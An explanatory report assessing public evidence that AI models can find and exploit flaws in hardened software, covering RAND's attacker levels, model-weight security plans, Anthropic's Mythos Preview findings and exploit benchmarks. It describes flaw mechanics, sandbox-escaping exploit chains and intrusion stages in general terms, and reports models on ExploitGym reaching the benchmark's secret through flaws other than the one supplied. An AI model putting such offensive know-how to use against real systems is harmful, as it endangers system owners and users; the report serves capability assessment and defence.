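# Public signs that AI can break into well-defended computer systems

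## What counts as a state-grade attack on a hardened target?

AI-enabled hacking is the use of artificial intelligence to find weaknesses in computer systems and break in through them. Attackers have automated parts of this work for decades, but language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now read code, run tools and try one approach after another with little supervision. Some of the skill in an attack can therefore come from a model instead of a person. It is hard to judge how close AI has come to what the best state agencies can do against a prepared defender, because those agencies do not publish their methods and AI developers publish only part of what they know about their models. Outsiders have to rely on public results, such as the flaws AI finds, the contests it enters and the attacks victims report.

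A hardened target is a system whose owner installs fixes for known flaws, limits access to it, monitors it and expects skilled attackers. A state-grade operation is an intrusion of a kind that only the most capable state agencies can mount. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the American research institute RAND on how AI companies could protect their models from theft, sorts attackers into five levels by their people, time and money. "State-grade" means the top level, OC5.

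### Flaws, exploits and chains

A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program misbehave. Suppose an image viewer sets aside memory for a picture based on the width and height listed in the file, but never checks whether the picture data fits. If it doesn't, the excess overwrites memory that the viewer needs for other things.

A common way to find such mistakes is fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes. A fuzzer would feed the viewer millions of slightly damaged pictures, and sooner or later one would declare a small size, contain too much data and crash the viewer. This requires no understanding of the program, so a crash alone is poor evidence of skill.

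An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants. For the image viewer, it would be a picture whose surplus data makes the viewer run the attacker's program instead of crashing. Turning a flaw into an exploit is often the hard step, and many flaws never become exploits. RAND counts almost 30,000 flaws reported over a decade with a "critical" severity score, or about 3,000 a year. A crowdsourced database listed at least 186 flaws discovered in 2022 that attackers had used, 47 of them of high or very high value to an attacker. The gap is large, though the two counts measure different things and the database can only list use that somebody noticed.

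A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed. If someone finds the image viewer's mistake and keeps quiet about it, even an owner who installs every update remains exposed. An n-day is publicly known and usually has a fix, but is still present on systems that haven't been updated. RAND's example is SamSam, ransomware (software that locks up data for money) that got into computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws dating from 2010 to 2012. Those victims were not hardened targets. N-days are of little use against an owner who patches within days, so the attacker needs zero-days, stolen passwords or help from inside. Even well-defended targets can be breached. An attack called Triangulation put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company.

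Attackers also need more than one exploit to break into well-built software. A modern web browser handles each page inside a sandbox, a sealed compartment with few rights over the rest of the computer. An attacker may need one exploit to run code inside the sandbox, another to get out of it and a third to take control of the operating system. Exploits used in sequence like this are called an exploit chain. A chain fails if any link fails, so if each of three links works half the time, independently of the others, the chain works one time in eight.

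### The stages of an intrusion

Getting code to run on one machine is early in the job. An intrusion into a company might go like this:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker learns who works there and what software they use.
2. First access: an accountant opens the booby-trapped picture.
3. More privileges: the accountant's account can do little, so the attacker acquires an administrator's rights.
4. Movement through the network: the attacker goes from the laptop to other machines until one of them holds something valuable.
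5. Staying hidden: the attacker avoids alarms and survives restarts and password changes, perhaps for months.
6. Taking data: the attacker copies the files out without anyone noticing the traffic.

The order varies, stages repeat, and staying hidden overlaps with most of the others. A defender who spots the intruder at any point may be able to end the operation, so monitoring belongs in the definition of a hardened target. The steps don't all have to be digital. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect AI companies' research secrets, notes that real campaigns typically combine several quite different techniques, in sequence or in parallel.

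### RAND's five levels of attacker

OC stands for operational capacity. RAND developed the scale partly from interviews with about 30 experts, including national security officials, industry security specialists and AI company staff. Each attacker level has a matching security level (SL), which describes a system that can withstand attackers at that level.

| Attacker level | Typical operations | People | Time | Budget | Matching security level |
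|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
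| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most standard state operations |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations |

The figures are rough ceilings for a single operation, not ratings of countries. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. An OC3 operation takes a few person-years of labour, an OC4 operation about a hundred, and an OC5 operation thousands.

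An insider, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, has far fewer resources than a crime syndicate but already has access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same.

AI could match the headcount of OC5 more easily than the rest of the definition, since a developer with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of a model. OC5 staff have expertise "years ahead" of the public state of the art, so a model could equal the best published security research and still be behind the agencies by an amount that outsiders can't measure. They include specialists in recruiting human sources and in physical operations, so RAND's list of attack routes includes bribery and armed break-ins as well as unpatched software. They also start with legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and infrastructure and access that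 their state has built up over decades. A model might therefore reach state standard at finding and using software flaws without being able to mount a state-grade operation. That would still matter a great deal, because the model could give groups now at OC3 the software capabilities of OC5.

The upper end of this scale rests on expert judgement. The experts' views were close on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do but varied more for OC4 and OC5. They disagreed even more about defence. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The wording of the security levels reflects this uncertainty, going from "likely" at SL1 to "could plausibly be claimed" at SL5. Any statement that AI has or has not reached OC5 is therefore vague in the same way.

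### Why defenders need warning

Defenders of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, need warning time because secure buildings, chips and vetted staff take years to put in place. Nevo also argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that attackers can adopt new AI tools faster than defenders can. Protection has to be in place before a theft because nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights.

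Estimates of how long SL5 will take differ. In 2024 RAND judged it "currently not possible", and Nevo and colleagues suggested that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more hopeful about facilities for running models that are already trained, and says builders could construct these to SL5 today with proven technology. They would need limited outside connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry, so they would suit a defence ministry better than a company with millions of online customers.

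*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, is the most detailed plan for the wider problem. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical work draws on security engineers from the leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that companies can't add quickly.

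The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. The last barrier is a physical limit on the rate of outgoing data. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, and at an illustrative limit of one megabit per second, sending out a single terabyte would take about three months.

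Some of this depends on parties the AI companies do not control. Chip makers need years to design in new security features, so their customers have to request them early. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state's attack at all.

The leading companies appear to be some way below this standard. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report in which two unnamed people put both companies at or just below level 3. Level 3 defences can keep out criminal syndicates but not a capable state. If the report is right and AI brings ordinary criminals closer to what only states can do now, many more attackers would be able to get past the companies' present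 defences.

### What makes a public result a signal

A signal is a public result that raises or lowers the probability that AI has a given attack capability. For example, if a model spends days attacking a well-defended test network and makes no progress, the probability should fall, at least for that model with those tools and that budget. How much it changes depends on how surprising the result would be if AI lacked the capability, and on what the result covers.

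One factor is how hard the target was to break into. The headline "AI hacks server" could describe an attack on a neglected machine with a default password or on a bank's main payment system. The details that distinguish these cases tend to be in the small print: which version of the software the testers used, how many people had already searched it for flaws, which protections were running, and whether anyone was monitoring the system who could have removed the intruder.

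How much people helped also matters. A researcher may choose the program, point the model at a suspicious stretch of code, throw out its false leads or repair an exploit that almost works. In each case, the researcher supplies some of the skill that the model seems to have shown. The "Critical" level for hacking on OpenAI's risk scale requires a model to succeed against hardened systems without human intervention.

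Results also differ in how much of an intrusion they cover. Finding a new flaw comes before first access, while a test on a simulated network may cover several stages, though often without live defenders. A model that scores well on each stage separately may still fail at a whole intrusion, because it can lose track of the task or set off an alarm between stages.

The last property is lag, the time between a capability existing somewhere and the public evidence of it. Suppose a developer's unreleased model finds a zero-day in January, the software's maker ships a fix in April, and the developer describes the discovery in May. The lag is four months from the discovery, but longer from the day the model could first have made it, and perhaps nobody knows when that was. Public dates therefore give only a minimum for the lag.

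The lag can be far longer for state attacks. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### A crash and a browser

Suppose two results are announced. In the first, a model crashed an obscure program, such as a converter for an old audio format that one volunteer maintains. In the second, a model took over a fully updated copy of a major web browser. The model's developers gave it the browser and told it to begin, and it produced a web page that lets an attacker control the computer of anyone who opens it.

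The crash is very weak evidence that the model can break into well-defended systems. Fuzzers that use no AI often crash neglected programs, so the announcement would be about as likely if the model had no unusual ability. Nobody had searched the converter carefully before, and the crash doesn't show that an attacker could use the flaw behind it.

The browser, by contrast, is a hardened target. Its makers employ security teams, fuzz the code continuously and pay outsiders who report flaws. To get past the sandbox, the model had to find several zero-days, turn each into an exploit and make them work together, which few human teams can do. That result is hard to explain unless the model has real capability.

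Small changes to the details would make this example much weaker evidence, though. If the browser was a month out of date, the model may have used n-days, whose fixes were already public. If the sandbox was switched off, the model didn't have to escape it, which is the hardest step in the chain. And if a researcher had marked the faulty function in advance, the researcher had already done most of the searching.

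Even in its strongest form, the browser result falls short of a state-grade operation. It covers only breaking into one machine and gaining greater privileges there. It does not show whether the model could cross a monitored network to a guarded server, stay there for months and steal terabytes of data, let alone recruit an employee. But a private stock of working zero-days in the best-tested software is one of a top agency's scarcer assets, and this result would be good evidence that others could have one too.

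The AI's developers could announce the converter crash the same afternoon, since hardly anyone uses the converter. They would probably wait weeks or months to announce the browser result, so that the browser's makers could write a fix and users could install it. By the time they published, they might well have a stronger model.

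## What does finding flaws in heavily tested code show?

Finding a zero-day is often the first step in attacking a fully patched system, and the step with the most public data. Flaws in neglected software, such as the audio converter, are weak evidence of skill. When engineers have fuzzed and reviewed a program for years, they have removed most of the simple mistakes, so whoever finds another flaw has either searched better or searched more. Much of the debate about AI discoveries is over which of these explains them.

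### What fuzzing misses

Modern fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new parts, and change those further. This method is very good at finding places where damaged data makes a program misuse its memory.

Fuzzing works badly when a flaw needs several rare conditions at once. A random guess matches a particular 32-bit number about once in four billion tries, and if the program behaves the same whether or not an input meets the first condition, nothing marks that input as worth keeping. Fuzzers also tend to miss logic errors, where the program does the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from the company that makes the Claude models, describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their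 identity. Software with such a flaw accepts the forgery and keeps running normally, so a reader of the code has to know what a certificate check is for to see that anything is wrong.

A fuzzer also tests only the code that someone has connected to it. In 2024 Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. SQLite's developers fuzz it heavily, but the standard fuzzing setup did not enable the extension that contained the flaw. This was an early sign that a model could find real flaws by reading code, though the fuzzers had not covered that code.

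The age of a flaw can mislead for the same reason. A mistake may survive for 20 years because it is hard to see or because nobody looked at that part of the code, and even projects with excellent reputations contain neglected code. Finding an old flaw is strong evidence of skill only if people seriously tested the same code in the meantime.

### From a few flaws to 500

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, gets more expert attention than most software. AI tools from more than one company have found flaws in it too. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws, noted that the startup AISLE found one OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw.

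The first very large count came in February 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 needed little or no prompting to find more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic listed three of them. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, noted that those three did not appear to have CVE numbers, the identifiers in the standard public catalogue of flaws, and wondered about the rest. A flaw can be real without a CVE number, since maintainers sometimes ship a fix without publishing a notice. But at that point, almost the only evidence for the figure of 500 was Anthropic's own statement.

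### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how a small team at the company tested it over several weeks. The team put a program and its source code in a sealed environment, started the model there, and gave it a paragraph essentially asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this as needed. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a demonstration.

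The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5. A file that only defined constants got a 1, while one that handled raw data from the internet might get a 5. The team then ran many copies of the model, starting with the highest-ranked files, and told each to concentrate on a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw. A last copy read each bug report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention.

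People chose the programs, built this setup and checked the results. After the first prompt, though, the model found almost all the flaws without help, so nobody had pointed it to a suspicious function. But it had the source code, which outsiders attacking commercial software often lack.

Its best-known find is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw combines two mistakes in code from 1998 that tracks which pieces of data have arrived over a network. The first is a missing check that lets another machine send a value far outside the normal range, which is usually harmless. The second crashes the system, but only if a number is both below one limit and above a higher one. This is normally impossible, but an extreme enough value makes the arithmetic wrap around, like an old car's odometer, and both comparisons come out true. An attacker could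 use the flaw to crash OpenBSD machines remotely and repeatedly.

A fuzzer would be unlikely to produce that combination, and a human reviewer would have to doubt something that looks obviously true to catch the flaw. So the flaw seems to have survived at least partly because it was hard to find, although OpenBSD's reputation doesn't prove that anyone had fuzzed this code.

The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. On RAND's scale, $20,000 is twice the budget of a lone professional hacker and a fiftieth of a crime syndicate's.

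The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, is better evidence that the AI can find hard-to-spot flaws, because FFmpeg's testing is better documented. Researchers have written papers on how to fuzz media libraries like it. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, with a special number for parts that belong to no slice. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame. If a frame has an extremely large number of slices, one slice's number matches the special number, and the program writes outside its memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it dangerous. Every fuzzer and reviewer after that missed it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, costing roughly $10,000, found this flaw and several others.

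Neither of these flaws is much use for breaking in. The OpenBSD one only lets an attacker crash the machine, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg one would be hard to exploit. The third flaw they describe in detail is in software that keeps cloud customers apart on a shared computer. The model tried and failed to build a working exploit for that flaw, though it did build working exploits for others.

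Anthropic also said it had found thousands more high- or critical-severity flaws. It hired security professionals to check the reports before sending them out. In the first 198 reports, the professionals' severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time.

### What Project Glasswing's partners found

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic reported that after a month, it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's result probably matters most,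 because Firefox is hardened against attack and the two versions are similar.

The totals have since grown much larger. In October Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own open-source scanning through October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of these had been rated high or critical so far. The company called this an undercount because its survey covered only some of the partners, and it expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check that claim. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, observes that flaws partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products never appear in the public record.

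The open-source part is easier to examine because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of it. In May, Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the dashboard's first figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
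| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The top row shows the number of possible flaws the models identified. People have to check most of them before reporting them, and Anthropic says this checking, rather than the search itself, now limits the pace of the work.

### Better models or more money?

These numbers don't establish that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than the models before it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence as of June by the research group Epoch AI, concluded that the model was a clear advance in building exploits, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding flaws in practice.

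The evidence for a jump in discovery looks strong. Epoch AI counted the high and critical flaws published by 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Among the partners, Mozilla rated the model as good as elite human researchers, though it hadn't found any new kinds of flaw, and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the newest AI models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But the partners weren't neutral, because they received free use of the model, worth up to $100 million across Glasswing. Older models might also have found most of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

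Epoch AI had two reasons to take this seriously. The first was AISLE's claim that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a known flaw is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system, so this claim is weaker than it sounds. The second reason, the result from curl, is harder to dismiss. Curl is a tool for transferring data and is among the most heavily audited programs in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview produced five reports, one of which described a real vulnerability of low severity, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview outdid the earlier tools.

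Some of Anthropic's internal tests come closer to holding effort constant. When Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source code, Opus 4.6 caused fewer than 300 crashes at the two lowest severity levels and Mythos Preview caused 595. In a later version of the test that Epoch AI cites, Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 61.5% of the time. So there was a real improvement, but nothing like the tenfold difference at Mozilla, which suggests that spending and effort explain a good part of the flood. (A stronger model may also work for longer in a single run, so even these comparisons aren't quite fair.)

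The best models' scores on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). However, the test gives the model a description of each flaw and asks for an input that triggers it. This leaves the model much less searching to do, so the scores don't settle whether it could find the flaws without a description.

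Epoch AI did credit Mythos Preview with fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, both of which save a lot of human time. Its main doubt is not very comforting for defenders, because if older and cheaper models could already find these flaws, more people have had that ability, and for longer, than the April announcement implied.

### How far to trust the counts

Developers choose which finds to describe, and a few impressive flaws are weak evidence about the typical one. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before revealing it, so that anyone can later check that the text hasn't changed. Withdrawn findings stay on the list. But in November the list had 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the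 candidates, and fingerprints don't show how many searches failed. To rule out selection, Anthropic would have to publish every project it searched, including those where it found nothing, with the number of runs and the cost. It did something similar for OpenBSD.

Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and judged 94.2% of them to be real flaws. Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawals in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The firms also give priority to candidates that look serious, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590.

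Curl provides a rough test of what happens without that filter. Its maintainers signed up for Anthropic's free scanning service and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in early November (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. By 9 November, according to VulnCheck, the maintainers had decided that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet ruled on the other nine. Curl is an unusually hard case, so maintainers' verdicts on a random sample of all the candidates would give a fairer figure.

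Severity ratings are the weakest part of the record. The 89% agreement in April now looks too optimistic to apply to the rest. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) were that serious. Maintainers' ratings were lower still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) used the public list to compare ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Maintainers may sometimes play down flaws in their own software, but they also know best how people use it.

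Even after these large reductions, reviewers had confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws in open-source code alone within about two months of the announcement. VulnCheck notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That is weak evidence about the model's ability, since Anthropic reports flaws so that maintainers can fix them, and attackers never use most flaws anyway. A count of flaws that let an attacker into a fully updated system with its normal protections on would be more useful than any severity rating.

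A test that separates skill from spending would give an older model, a newer model, a good fuzzer and a human team the same budget and the same well-tested code. Judges would then assess the results without knowing which of them made each finding. In June, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

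## Can AI turn flaws into working exploits?

People who dispute the counts of AI-found flaws mostly disagree about how serious the flaws are. A working exploit largely settles that, because the attacker's code either runs on the target or doesn't. Building an exploit also takes different skills from finding a flaw. A researcher may find a flaw just by noticing that a program can write outside its memory, but an attacker has to control what it writes and where, while defences designed to prevent this are running. Models learned to build exploits later than they learned to find flaws. In early 2026, when Opus 4.6 was finding hundreds of serious flaws, its success rate at building exploits without help was close to zero, according to Carlini and colleagues.

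### Why one flaw is rarely enough

The makers of operating systems and browsers expect some flaws to survive testing, so they add defences that make flaws hard to exploit. One defence randomises the memory layout, so a program's code and data sit at different addresses each time it starts. An attacker who can overwrite memory then doesn't know what is at any given address, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Sandboxes are another defence. Operating systems also separate ordinary programs from the kernel, the core that controls memory, files and hardware. Programs can't write to the kernel's memory, which helps keep one user out of another's files.

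A single flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading a piece of kernel memory or writing to it. An attacker needs both, because gaining new rights requires changing memory, and the attacker must first read it to find out where to write. Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen Linux kernel exploits that chained two to four flaws in this way to gain full control of the machine.

Those chains start from an ordinary account on the computer. The model had less success from outside. It found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't managed to exploit any of them, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. It did take over machines remotely through a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system, without human help after the first prompt. However, the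 defences that normally stop this kind of attack didn't cover that code, so the exploit is good evidence that the model can work autonomously but weak evidence that it can defeat defences.

The browser results are stronger. Mythos Preview exploited flaws in every major browser, and one of its exploits chained four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. For another, researchers worked with the model to extend its exploit into a web page that let an attacker write to the kernel of a visitor's computer, so that result partly reflects human skill. Anthropic withheld the details because the browser makers had not yet fixed the flaws.

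### What the tests measure

Individual exploits don't show how often a model fails, so tests with a fixed list of targets are useful. Carlini and colleagues ran two such tests at Anthropic. One used flaws in the Firefox browser, and the other graded the worst crash a model could cause in open-source code. Academic researchers led the work on two more, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) and *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic study by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (May 2026), covers Mythos Preview's results on both academic tests and adds SCONE-bench, a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency.

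| Test | Did the model get the flaw? | Were the defences on? | Attempts | Mythos Preview's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Yes | No sandbox or other outer layers | Several hundred in total | 181 working exploits |
| ExploitGym | Yes, with an input that triggers it | Off, then on for a rerun of the successes | One, of up to two hours | 157 of 898; 45 with defences on |
| ExploitBench | Yes, with the fix | On, but only for the browser's script engine | Three, of up to 300 steps | 18 of 41 |
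| Graded crashes | No | Fully patched; other defences not specified | One at each of about 7,000 entry points | Full control of ten targets |
| SCONE-bench | No | Not comparable | Eight per contract | 12 of 12 |

The Firefox test gives the clearest comparison between models. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws itself, yet it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Many of its 181 successful attempts probably used the same flaws, since *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the test, lists 50 categories of crash as the starting material. The test ran without Firefox's sandbox, so none of the exploits would have been enough to take over a Firefox user's computer.

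Wang and colleagues measured how much the defences matter. They tested AI models on flaws in ordinary programs, in the Linux kernel and in V8, the engine that runs web pages' JavaScript code in Chrome. To succeed, a model had to retrieve a secret that it could reach only by running unauthorised code. With the defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. The researchers then switched the standard defences on and reran the successes. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45, a drop of about 70%, and GPT-5.5 on 21. GPT-5.4 fell from 54 to 3, and the four other models fell to zero.

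A failure on ExploitGym doesn't always mean that the model lacked skill, since nobody can exploit some of these flaws. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that they thought 60–70% were exploitable with the defences off. The success count also excludes 69 cases in which Mythos Preview got the secret by using a different flaw from the one supplied. In a few runs, models abandoned the supplied flaw as useless and searched for a new one.

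ExploitBench has fewer flaws but more realistic conditions. All 41 flaws are in V8, with its normal defences running, and automatic checks track progress through 16 stages between reaching the faulty code and running the attacker's own code. The eight publicly available models reached the faulty code for at least 38 of the flaws, and most could cause crashes with many of them. None ran the attacker's code in the standard setup, although GPT-5.5 did so once when Lee and Brumley ran it inside OpenAI's coding tool. These results suggest that causing a crash is weak evidence that a model can exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview had 18 full successes, but each gives control of only about one browser tab, and an attacker would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox.

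One of those exploits, written by Mythos Preview, worked almost every time, while the published exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. That reliability matters to an attacker who may get only one chance. Cheng and colleagues report that Lee had privately discussed the plan Mythos Preview used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Nobody had published the plan, so the model probably didn't just reproduce it from its training data.

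In all three of these tests, people or earlier models had already found the flaws. In the graded test, the model has to both find a flaw and exploit it. The test has five levels, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 got no further than the third level, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched targets. Mythos Preview ran once at each of about 7,000 entry points, so ten successes is a low rate, but nobody told the model where a flaw might be, or whether there was one. Engineers made these entry points for fuzzers, however, so taking control through one is not yet an attack on a finished product.

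On SCONE-bench, Mythos Preview found and exploited a flaw in each of the 12 smart contracts and took a simulated $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million. Real attackers robbed these contracts after the models' training data ended, so the models probably weren't recalling known attacks. But an attacker on a smart contract doesn't have to get past randomised memory or escape a sandbox, so this result is weak evidence about AI's ability to exploit browsers or operating systems.

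### What repeated attempts buy

Attackers can usually practise on their own copy of the software, where failure costs only money and a working exploit is easy to recognise, so a low success rate may be enough. If a model has a 10% chance of exploiting a particular flaw on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 65% after 10 attempts, 90% after 22 and 99% after 44.

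Mythos Preview's attempts on ExploitBench cost $204 each on average. At that price, the 44 attempts needed for near-certain success would cost about $9,000. That is within the $10,000 budget that RAND assumes for a lone professional hacker's whole operation, and slightly less than the $10,000 that Google offers to the first person who submits a working exploit for each of these V8 flaws.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the model has some chance of exploiting every flaw. ExploitBench allows a rough check because Lee and Brumley ran a second set of three attempts per flaw, with automatic prompts that told the model to keep going or wrap up. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 flaws in the standard set and 16 in the second. If all the flaws had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the model should have succeeded on about 27 flaws across both sets, but it succeeded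 on 21. Of the 23 flaws it failed to exploit in the standard set, it exploited only three in the second.

So repetition can make success nearly certain for a flaw the model is capable of exploiting, but it helps much less with others. Extra time doesn't always help either. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit on ExploitGym to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well past two hours. Repetition is also much riskier against a live, monitored target, where a failed attempt may crash something and alert the defenders.

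### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which involve building exploits, into a single index. The best models' scores had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 with a score that the trend would have reached around November, which put it about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

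The interval is wide, and a few tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench, account for much of the jump. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on some of them. But even the low end of the interval puts the model ahead of trend, and the Firefox result also suggests that it is ahead.

Some observers had nevertheless thought that GPT-5.5 was just as good. The confusion came partly from scores for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly from saturated benchmarks such as CyberGym, on which the best models already score close to the maximum. In CyberGym, a model only has to cause a crash, on one scored attempt. It doesn't have to build an exploit or get past any defences. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports June scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, 83.8% for Mythos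 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the test's flaw descriptions are too vague to use, which would limit scores to about 95%, and suspects that the real limit is lower.

A high score on a saturated test still establishes a minimum level of ability, but it can't show which of two leading models is better or by how much, and it will barely rise the next time models improve sharply. Scores on ExploitGym are still far from the maximum. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and Mythos 5 scored 28.4%, although different test conditions may explain some of that gap.

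### Scores in late 2026

ExploitBench lasted about four months before it was saturated too. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model, reports a score of 100% for Astra, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. Astra had five attempts at each flaw and reached 100% even at the lowest effort setting tested.

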